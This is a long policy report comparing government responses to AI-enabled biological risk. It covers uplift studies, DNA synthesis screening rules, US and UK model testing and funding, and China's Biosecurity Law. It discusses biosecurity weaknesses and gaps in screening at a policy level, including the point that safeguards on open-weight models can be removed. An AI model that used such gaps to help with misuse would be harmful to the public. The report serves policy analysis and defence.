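# How governments outside the United States and Britain address AI-enabled biological risk

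## How AI changes biological risk, and where governments can act

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that AI systems help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin, on purpose or by accident. The United States and Britain have discussed this danger more openly than most governments. China, the European Union, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, India, Singapore and France have responded in ways that range from binding law to strategy papers and voluntary standards. Their responses can be compared on five measures: whether a government officially recognises the threat, requires makers of synthetic DNA to check their orders, has a state body that tests AI models, places legal duties on AI developers, and has set aside money or institutions to address the risk. Each measure corresponds to a way AI could help cause harm or a step at which a government could stop it.

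### General-purpose models and biological design tools

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, help with biology mostly by explaining it. They can gather scattered published information, put it in terms a beginner can follow, and help work out why an experiment failed. The main worry about them is therefore that more people could attempt something harmful. Biological design tools are specialised models trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, to predict or design proteins, genes or other molecules. Most of these tools would be of little use to a beginner, but a skilled biologist can use them to find molecules that do not exist in nature. The main worry about design tools is therefore that they could help capable people do more harm than they otherwise could.

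The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives examples of both. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Researchers also used a model trained on biological data to generate a significantly modified virus, the first genome-scale design by generative AI. The virus infects bacteria, not people. The two kinds of system are becoming harder to distinguish, because AI agents can now operate design software for users and developers are adding chat interfaces to it. The panel found little research on how much this widens access, and experts still disagree about whether AI mainly helps specialists or novices.

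The more practical difference for governments is who controls the systems. A few large companies make the leading general-purpose models, and in 2025 several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Design tools come from many university groups and firms, and most are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards of any kind in only 3%. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A law that covers only the developers of large general-purpose models would probably miss most of these tools.

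Neither kind of system makes anything physical. A design for a protein or a genome is a sequence of letters in a file. Somebody still has to obtain the DNA, get it to work in living cells and test the result, which takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill. Some of that skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn through laboratory work. AI-generated designs often do not work as intended, so even a legitimate designer needs laboratory tests to find the ones that do.

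These barriers may be weakening. General-purpose models can already supply some tacit knowledge, for instance by troubleshooting over video. Cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, are also becoming more useful. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that people remain essential for oversight and implementation, but that partial automation may spread skills whose scarcity used to hold back weapons development.

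### The evidence on uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. Policymakers need to know this more than anything else about general-purpose models, but it is hard to measure. A realistic study of weapons development could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers measure how much AI helps people with similar but harmless procedures. Governments often classify the relevant data, and developers report their results in varying detail or withhold them.

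Early uplift studies found no effect or small effects that were generally not statistically significant, though their samples were small and the models they tested soon went out of date. A later trial reported by Anthropic found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, compared with the internet alone. The panel's October 2025 update called the evidence "limited and contested".

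The largest public trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 18 February 2026. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Both groups worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with no instruction beyond safety training and an introduction to language models. They attempted five tasks that together represented making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a benign virus as the target. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant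 was in. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block harmful requests.

| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only | P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
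| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this favourable to the language models if they made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trial found no significant effect on the main outcome or on any single task across all participants. The only significant gain in success rates was in cell growth, among people who attended nearly every session.

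Some secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that access lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and participants with language models found them less useful in week eight than in week two.

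I would not read the headline figure as reassurance.

A result of four successes against five is consistent with models giving novices no help and with models more than doubling their chances. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the work proved harder than expected for almost everyone. They later calculated that, at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

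The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one continuous project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. It tested beginners using chat models, so its results don't apply to trained biologists using design tools.

The trial's results also date quickly. Participants got GPT-5 only on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and had no Claude model newer than Opus 4.1. On the DNA assembly task, the models frequently produced wrong sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, biology-specific systems make significantly fewer such errors. They also expect people to get better at using the models, and they warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. A government setting policy in late 2026 can use the trial as a baseline for mid-2025 models, but not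 as a measure of how much later models help.

### Where a government can act

The first place to act is the AI model. A government can test models itself, usually through an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models or develops testing methods. It can also require developers to assess and reduce the risk. To reduce it, developers can leave pathogen data out of training, train models to refuse certain requests, or restrict a risky tool to vetted users. However, many of these safeguards lack thorough testing, and users can remove them from open-weight models.

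Governments can also act at a later step, when someone orders synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA and RNA to order for laboratories worldwide, and a modified pathogen would most likely start from such material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Synthesis screening consists of two checks on these orders. In the sequence check, software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an employee reviews any match. In the customer check, the company confirms who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. The customer check matters because vaccine and diagnostic researchers have good reasons to order sequences that the sequence check flags.

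Much of this screening is voluntary. In 2009 manufacturers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol for both checks. Members pay for screening, while competitors outside the consortium can avoid that cost. This is the main argument for a legal duty that binds every supplier in a market.

Governments have regulated laboratories for longer. They license work with dangerous pathogens, require inventories and vet staff. Some also review dual-use research, which is legitimate life-science research whose results could be used to cause serious harm. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) recommends that a committee inside each institution review risky work first, with a national regulator above it.

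If prevention fails, surveillance can detect an unusual outbreak early, and broad-spectrum antivirals, rapid vaccine development and cleaner indoor air can limit the damage. These measures also help against natural epidemics, so they are easier to justify, and a government can fund them without taking a view on AI. A large pandemic budget is therefore poor evidence that a government has AI-enabled risk in mind.

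### Two meanings of biosecurity

The word "biosecurity" causes a similar difficulty. WHO uses it in the laboratory sense, to mean protecting and controlling biological material, technology and information to prevent unauthorised access, theft, misuse or release. It distinguishes biosecurity from biosafety, the measures "to prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their inadvertent release".

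The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) uses "biosecurity" much more broadly. FAO's *Biosecurity principles and components*, part of a 2007 toolkit, defines it as managing risks to human, animal and plant life and health and to the environment. This includes food safety, animal and plant pests and diseases, diseases that pass from animals to people, genetically modified organisms and invasive species. The two senses overlap slightly, since FAO says biosecurity may include protecting the food supply from terrorism, but WHO expressly warns readers not to confuse them. Australia and New Zealand, for example, have biosecurity laws, agencies and large budgets, but chiefly to protect farms and ecosystems at the border.

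### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, binds 189 states, nearly all of the world's. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, or to help anyone else get them. It has no verification system, so a state that suspects a breach can only consult the other parties or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

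The Convention affects domestic policy mainly through Article IV, which requires each party to take whatever national measures are necessary to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its territory, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA). The treaty leaves the choice of measures to the state. Negotiators are trying to strengthen it before a review conference in 2027, and verification is on their agenda. In *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), David Stiefel and Gabrielle Essix of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, reported that the August 2026 session made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, but that controls on transfers of materials and technology remained deeply contested. At that point the working group had five negotiating days left. In November,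 Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, argued that any new measures must cover both AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture.

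## What the United States and Britain do

The Biological Weapons Convention lets each state choose how to prevent biological weapons at home. The United States addresses AI-enabled biological risk mainly by attaching conditions to federal research money. Britain tests AI models and publishes voluntary guidance on synthetic DNA, and in October 2026 it announced a publicly funded laboratory to work on the problem. Neither country has a national law requiring AI developers to guard against biological misuse.

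### The American rule on synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. It requires everyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same condition covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

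To gain certification, a supplier must put every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence) through a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run adversarial tests on screeners and suppliers. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the policy, treats verification and penalties as the main advances on the 2024 framework that the policy replaced.

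The White House requires federally funded customers to buy DNA only from companies that screen, rather than ordering the companies themselves to screen. A researcher who breaks the rule can lose federal money immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution. The government can also use the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding it.

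Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. A supplier that also has federally funded customers may decide to screen every order, but the policy only encourages this. A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, so the policy reduces the cost disadvantage of companies that screen but doesn't remove it. The policy is also fairly easy to undo, because a later president can revise it without Congress.

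Funding may be the more immediate problem. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the funds, according to a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science* (王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule covers only newly made synthesisers, and that manufacturers need not take back the machines already in laboratories. She also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, since screening is only one defence among many. The government is phasing the policy in over 340 days, so it will not take full effect until October 2027.

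Extending the rule to the whole market would probably take legislation. Senator Tom Cotton's bill S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House has a similar bill, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two and pass the combined bill early in its next term. Major American synthesis companies support a law for the entire market.

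Even a rule tied to American grants could change behaviour abroad. Before the November policy, Hopkins (2026) wrote in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American conditions on market access might spread screening worldwide through economic incentives, without a treaty. A foreign company that wants to sell to American universities now has a reason to seek certification. This complicates comparisons between countries, because a company in a country with no screening law may screen carefully to keep its American customers, without any action by its own government.

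### The July policy and purely computational research

Like the screening rule, a separate policy works through federal funding, but it governs experiments rather than materials. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and that could seriously harm society. The government can fund work that might lead to such a result only after an independent body has reviewed it. It will also not fund life-science research in "countries of concern", or research abroad by institutions or individuals on its lists.

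The policy applies if a researcher proposes to create or modify an agent of the prohibited kind, including one that came from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if the software designs new forms of biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part. A university group can therefore build a biological design tool with federal money and publish it without triggering the ban.

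There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there, because a design does no harm until somebody builds it, most design work serves medicine, and a ban on software would be hard to define. But a reviewer of a proposed experiment sees only what one laboratory intends to do with a tool. Once the tool is public, people without federal funding can use it, and the policy doesn't cover them. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor how AI and biology are converging, so somebody will be responsible for noticing if the line no longer makes sense.

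Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. A 2025 executive order's suspension of potentially dangerous gain-of-function research remains in place until the new system is running. For institutions that take no federal money, the policy is only a strong recommendation, although ignoring it may harm their chances of funding later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research, whoever pays for it, would require a new law.

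### Federal model testing, law and staff

Federal testing of AI models depends on the developers' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit that replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, evaluates models for national security risks, including biological ones. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order calling on technology firms to give the government voluntary access to their models. He did not require developers to obtain approval, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

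Concern about hacking, more than biology, seems to have prompted this interest in testing. At first the administration concentrated on removing obstacles to AI development. It began to favour some government control over unreleased systems after new models proved able to break into computer networks, according to *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, the Ukrainian news agency UNN's summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. OpenAI has since briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats.

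No general federal law requires AI developers to address biological risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated 16 November) reports that Congress has not enacted broad powers to regulate AI. The November screening policy imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models or design tools. Even in biology, the only federal rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a limited list of pathogens and toxins.

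Companies fill some of the gap themselves. OpenAI published a framework in May 2026 for assessing and reducing risks, including chemical and biological ones. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a public agency, which is more than any federal law requires. Some states have gone further than Congress. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help someone make biological weapons.

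The White House also has fewer people working on biosecurity than at the end of the Biden presidency, when it had about 30 specialists. After Trump returned, the administration cut the team so far that at times nobody worked only on biosecurity. By August 2026 the White House relied on a small group that included a junior research fellow without access to classified information, a part-time employee of the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. These figures come second-hand, through UNN, and leave out the much larger staffs of the health and defence departments, so they are a better guide to the government's ability to coordinate its policies than to its total effort. Still, the administration published both of its biological policies in 2026 with very few specialists at the centre, and it will need people to carry them out.

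### Britain: testing without compulsion

Britain specialises in testing AI models through its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Institute tests leading models for dangerous capabilities, in some cases before release. In chemistry and biology, it tests how a model's knowledge compares with that of specialists, how far the model can help someone plan or troubleshoot laboratory work, and how well the developer's safeguards resist attack. The Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some of its chemistry and biology tests.

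Those tests measure knowledge and advice, not success in a laboratory. They give the British government its own evidence, so it need not rely on what the companies choose to publish. But the Institute depends on voluntary access and cannot block a release. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the Institute. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most advanced models.

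Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy commits the government to preventing the misuse of engineering biology, the deliberate redesign of living systems. Under that strategy, ministers published screening guidance for synthetic DNA in 2024. The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* warns that tools such as AI may increase the risks of engineering biology. It covers every supplier and user operating in the country, including the private buyers that the American rule leaves out. The guidance is voluntary, and nobody loses money or breaks the law by ignoring it.

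In August 2026, ministers were considering whether to change that. One option was to amend existing law to require suppliers to check that customers were legitimate and report worrying orders to the authorities, The Straits Times reported, citing people familiar with the discussions. Officials were also weighing whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data. None of the American federal rules described above covers that kind of data. The science department has commissioned a survey with RAND Europe on how suppliers and users apply screening in practice and how it is monitored.

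### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which it described as the world's first organisation dedicated to AI biosecurity. The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support. Because the companies are contributing in kind, with credits for their own products, calling the lab a £300 million institution would be misleading.

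The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. It will be an independent non-profit organisation with a scientific advisory committee, and it will work with the agencies for public health, animal and plant health, and defence science. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes AI models for biology, will also take part. The lab's first tasks mostly support the defences that apply once prevention has failed, and do not include testing chatbots for dangerous knowledge or checking DNA orders.

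This money differs from an ordinary pandemic budget because the government justified the lab partly by saying that capable AI systems create new biological risks and could make harmful activity easier. It is much less clear what the lab will achieve. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, noted that the announcement didn't name a director, site or start date, or say how long the government would take to spend the £100 million. The lab will also depend on companies whose models are part of the risk it exists to reduce, which could become awkward if its research supports stricter rules for them.

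### Five measures for comparing governments

The records of the United States and Britain suggest what a serious response could include. The table gives a threshold for each measure and each country's position in early December 2026.

| Measure | What meets it | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official recognition of the threat | A government law, strategy or policy that links AI to biological harm | Yes | Yes |
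| Binding synthesis screening | A rule with penalties that requires checks on orders and customers | Partly: federally funded buyers only, with full force in October 2027 | No: guidance only |
| State testing of models | A public body that itself tests AI models for dangerous biological capabilities | Yes, with developers' consent | Yes, with developers' consent |
| Legal duties on AI developers | A national or EU-wide law that requires developers to assess or reduce risks, biological misuse among them | No | No |
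| Dedicated money or institutions | Public money or a public body with AI-enabled biological risk as a stated purpose | Limited: a monitoring group and a small White House staff | Yes: the AI Biosecurity Lab |

To meet the threshold for official recognition, a government must connect AI with biology. A strategy that warns about AI in one chapter and pathogens in another does not count, nor does a report by outside advisers until the government adopts its finding. Synthesis screening must be compulsory to count, which excludes industry protocols, technical standards and draft laws. A rule that binds only part of the market, as the American one does, counts in part.

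An AI safety institute meets the testing measure only if it runs biological tests on models. Writing test methods for others counts for less, and testing for bias or reliability does not count. A law on AI developers need not name pathogens if its wording plainly covers help with weapons of mass destruction, but a voluntary code is not enough. General budgets for AI research, pandemics or farm biosecurity do not meet the money measure, whatever their size.

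Scores on these measures do not rank countries by safety. A country with strict pathogen laws and no advanced AI companies may have good reasons not to test models, and a government that tests models may be unable to act on what it finds. Neither of the two leaders, the United States and Britain, has placed national legal duties on AI developers, so a government that does goes further than both on that measure, even if it has done nothing on the other four.

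## China's Biosecurity Law and its control of engineered biology

China controls engineered biology through a national law that carries penalties and applies to civilian laboratories and companies regardless of who funds their work. The American rules described above mostly bind people who take federal money, and the British guidance on synthetic DNA is voluntary. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Biosecurity Law on 17 October 2020, effective 15 April 2021, and amended it on 26 April 2024, according to NPC Observer's legislation page, *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law gives officials strong powers over laboratories, pathogens and equipment, but it does not mention artificial intelligence or require makers of synthetic DNA to check their orders.

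### A very wide definition

Article 2 defines biosecurity as a condition in which the state can prevent and respond to threats from dangerous biological agents, biotechnology develops in a stable and healthy way, and people and ecosystems are relatively free from danger. The country must also be able to protect its security and sustainable development in the biological field.

The official Chinese text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国生物安全法* (2020), applies this definition to eight kinds of activity:

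- controlling major outbreaks of human, animal and plant disease
- researching, developing and applying biotechnology
- managing the safety of pathogen laboratories
- managing human genetic resources and other biological resources
- keeping out invasive species and protecting biodiversity
- dealing with microbes that resist drugs
- preventing bioterrorism and defending against biological weapons
- other activities related to biosecurity

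The list covers biosafety as well as biosecurity, in both its laboratory sense and its broader farm and ecosystem sense. The Chinese term, *shengwu anquan*, can mean either biosafety or biosecurity, so translators have published the amended text both as the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2024)* (2024) and as the *Biosafety Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024). A Chinese official who reports progress on biosecurity may therefore be talking about African swine fever or smuggled plants.

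The definition is also unusual because it counts the healthy development of biotechnology as part of biosecurity. Article 5 encourages innovation and support for the industry, an aim that China also pursues through its bioeconomy plans. When the drafters presented the bill in 2019, they argued that China lagged in biotechnology research and infrastructure and had few original biosecurity technologies.

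The law also declares China's sovereignty over its human genetic and biological resources, in Article 53. Under Article 56, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese human genetic resources inside the country, or send them abroad. These provisions address the fear that foreigners will exploit Chinese biological material and data, which is a different concern from terrorists using chatbots.

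### From SARS to national security

The law's breadth reflects nearly two decades of outbreaks and accidents. The SARS epidemic of 2003 exposed weaknesses in disease surveillance, laboratory procedures and coordination between agencies. In 2004 researchers caught the SARS virus at a Beijing laboratory and infected others, and later that year the government issued national rules for pathogen laboratories.

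On 15 April 2014 President Xi Jinping set out what he called a holistic approach to national security, which extended the idea of security beyond military and political threats to fields such as the economy, technology and ecology. Biosecurity was not among the eleven fields he listed, although some accounts say it became part of national security with this speech. His approach did make it easier to add. The Biosecurity Law took effect on 15 April 2021, the speech's seventh anniversary.

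According to the legislature's records, Gao Hucheng, who chaired the committee that drafted the bill, told the Standing Committee in October 2019 that the Communist Party's leaders had made biosecurity part of their national security strategy. He cited SARS, Ebola, African swine fever, bioterrorism, laboratory leaks and the misuse of biotechnology. He said that existing law had no suitable penalties for recent cases of misuse. Gao didn't name any, but the best known was the case of He Jiankui, a scientist who had announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin babies.

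Lawmakers then revised the bill in response to COVID-19. In April 2020 they reported that Xi wanted biosecurity brought into the "national security system", and they added a clause calling it an important part of national security. They also added duties to monitor disease actively, report outbreaks and trace their source. The revision also specified three risk classes for biotechnology research, after some Standing Committee members, government departments and experts warned that the technology could be misused. The legislature finished the law two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

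### How the law governs engineered biology

Article 85 defines biotechnology research, development and application as work that uses scientific and engineering principles to understand, modify, synthesise or use living things. This definition clearly covers synthetic biology, although the law does not use that term.

A Chinese company that wants to engineer a virus for a vaccine must first check that the project is lawful, because Article 34 of the Biosecurity Law bans biotechnology work that endangers public health, damages biological resources or disrupts ecosystems. Article 36 divides research and development into high, medium and low risk, according to the harm it could do to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. The ministries responsible for science, health and agriculture write the criteria and the lists of activities in each class. Under Article 37, the company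 must determine its project's risk class and keep monitoring for changes in the risk.

Article 38 allows only legal entities established in China, such as companies or universities, to carry out high- or medium-risk projects. The entity must either obtain approval, which officials can refuse, or file a record, which mainly notifies them of the work. Article 38 does not specify which requirement applies to which risk class. The entity must also assess the risks and write a control plan and an emergency plan. Low-risk projects need no permission under this article, but the organization must still follow national safety rules, train its staff, carry out inspections and report regularly.

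Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law regulates important equipment and special biological agents that ministries place on a control list. An organization that buys or imports a listed item must register it and report it to the government, so that officials can trace it later. Individuals may not buy or hold listed items. The law itself names no machine, organism or genetic sequence. Ministries decide what to list, and under Article 18 they can change their lists without the legislature's approval.

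Because the company is working with a virus, it must also follow the rules for pathogen laboratories. It must get approval for its laboratory or file a record of it, and do each experiment at the required containment level. High-containment laboratories need permission from provincial or higher authorities for experiments with highly dangerous pathogens, and the police supervise their security. Experiments on a pathogen that has never appeared in China, or that the authorities have declared eradicated there, also need approval. Individuals may not set up pathogen laboratories or do pathogen experiments.

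Article 20 also gives ministries a more general power to review any major biological matter or activity that affects or might affect national security.

The penalties vary a great deal with the offence.

| Offence | Main penalties |
| --- | --- |
| Doing prohibited biotechnology work (Article 74) | Fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan; responsible individuals face fines and bans from such work of ten years to life |
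| Breaking national safety rules for biotechnology research (Article 75) | Warning and possible fine of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan; 200,000 to 2 million yuan if the offender refuses to correct the fault or causes serious harm |
| Failing to register listed items, or holding them as an individual (Article 78) | Confiscation of illegal gains, warning and possible fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Doing pathogen experiments in a laboratory of the wrong level, or dangerous ones without approval (Article 76) | Order to stop, destruction or surrender of the pathogens, and a warning; dismissal of those responsible if serious harm follows |
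| Collecting or exporting Chinese human genetic resources as a foreign organisation (Article 80) | Fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times the illegal gains if these reach 1 million yuan |

(The official English translation, China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), gives the higher fine in Article 75 wrongly, by repeating the lower range.)

A foreign organisation that takes genetic samples faces the same fines as someone who does prohibited biotechnology work. An unauthorised experiment with a dangerous pathogen carries no fine under Article 76, although Articles 82 and 83 allow prosecution and penalties under other laws. The draft bill included criminal offences, but lawmakers removed them in 2020 to keep the criminal code as the only source of offences. An amendment to the code that December made it a crime to implant gene-edited human embryos.

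China's controls on engineered organisms and the laboratories that handle them go further than the American ones. They apply to private companies that take no public money, and managers who break them can lose their careers. American rules are more precise on one step, the sale of synthetic DNA.

### Where AI and synthetic DNA fit

None of the law's 88 articles mentions AI. The Standing Committee did not add it when it amended the law in April 2024, about 17 months after ChatGPT appeared. The amendment moved responsibility for human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities, following a government reorganisation announced in March 2023, and left the rules for engineered biology unchanged. *《人类遗传资源管理条例》再次修订*, by the lawyers 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2024), had predicted the amendment a few weeks earlier, when the government made the same change to its regulation on human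 genetic resources.

Some articles could still apply to AI. Article 61 prohibits helping others to develop or acquire biological weapons in any way, which would presumably cover a person who knowingly used an AI system to do so. Article 62 instructs ministries to list organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could serve bioterrorism, and a ministry could try to list a biological design tool. Article 85 defines biotechnology research to include work to understand living things, so officials might also argue that purely computational research belongs in the risk classes. The American policy of July 2026 generally excludes such research.

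The Biosecurity Law places no clear duty on AI developers. It does not require anyone to test a chatbot for biological knowledge, limit access to a biological design tool or report a model's dangerous capabilities. China's rules and standards for AI come from other authorities.

Synthetic DNA is much closer to the law's subject, but no article requires companies that make it to screen their orders or customers. They must meet only the general safety duties for biotechnology. Article 39 comes nearest to requiring screening. If a ministry put certain DNA fragments or benchtop synthesisers on the control list, buyers would have to register them and individuals could not hold them. Officials would then know who had bought a listed item, but not what a buyer made on a synthesiser, and nobody would have to check a sequence that wasn't listed.

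No Chinese rule in force or published in draft by early December 2026 appears to close this gap. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, June 2026) states that order screening had become central to biosecurity policy in several jurisdictions, and gives the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and Britain as examples. China's absence from these examples is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what the law contains. China therefore does not meet the test for binding synthesis screening.

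Ministries have been writing detailed rules for other areas the law covers. The General Administration of Customs' regulation *中华人民共和国海关进出境特殊货物物品卫生检疫管理规定* (2026), based partly on the law, took effect on 1 August 2026. It classifies by risk the human tissue, pathogens and biological products that cross the border, and sets approvals and inspections to match. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reported that the National Health Commission published draft rules in April on approving new biomedical treatments for use in patients, partly because some institutions were profiting from experimental therapies. Article 40 of the Biosecurity Law already requires ethical review of clinical research on such technologies. Neither the customs regulation nor the draft rules cover DNA that a laboratory in China orders from a supplier in China.

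Some Chinese suppliers may screen orders anyway. GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing, helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, and other companies may seek American certification to win federally funded customers. These incentives are weaker for a supplier that sells only within China and does not belong to the consortium.

China could impose screening on its whole market more easily than the United States could. Chinese ministries already have the power to write lists and standards for biological materials and equipment, so they could probably start with a regulation instead of a new law.

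### What critics find weak

In the Chinese journal article *现代病原微生物技术发展中的生物安全法律规制问题研究*, 霍, 王 and 李 (2025) concluded that the amended law lags behind gene editing and synthetic biology. They found weaknesses in how it adapts to new technology, assesses risk and supports international cooperation. Their proposals include a regular process for updating the law, better risk assessment and more transparency.

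Ministries are likely to have trouble coordinating. Gao described a system in which separate departments manage biosecurity and a national coordination mechanism settles disputes. The mechanism includes health, agriculture, science and foreign affairs officials, as well as military bodies. An engineered animal virus could concern several of them at once, and the law doesn't specify who would lead. Article 11 allows other departments to join but does not name the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that oversees much of the country's AI. An official who finds a biological problem in an AI model may therefore have to take it to a group set up for epidemics and laboratories.

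Oversight of dual-use research is also limited. The law's risk classes depend on how much harm the work could do, which may capture some research that others could misuse. But the law does not require institutions to review separately whether published results or software could help an attacker, as WHO recommends they do. The drafters considered a wider role for ethical review but decided against it after most of the departments and experts they consulted advised caution. They kept a general ethical principle and required review only for clinical research on new biomedical technologies.

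Enforcement is harder to judge from outside. County governments share responsibility for inspections, and many probably lack specialists, although Article 25 requires them to bring in experts for technical work. Article 86 keeps some biosecurity information secret, and under Article 87 the Central Military Commission writes separate rules for the armed forces. The law's heavy penalties are therefore weak evidence of how closely officials monitor any particular laboratory.

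Supporters see the law as general by design. *Significance of and outlook for the Biosecurity Law* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it as China's first comprehensive and overarching law on biosecurity. Gao told lawmakers that they needed a basic law that left room for more specific ones, which would explain why the Biosecurity Law names neither AI nor DNA synthesis. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the text is vague, since ministries can update a list faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It is less convincing on synthetic DNA, because the ministries have had the necessary powers for more than five years and have apparently not used them to require screening.

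### The Tianjin Guidelines and official statements

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, published in July 2021, are voluntary and are China's best-known contribution to international biosecurity. Tianjin University developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, with help from scientists in about 20 countries. China and Pakistan had earlier proposed a model code of conduct to members of the Biological Weapons Convention.

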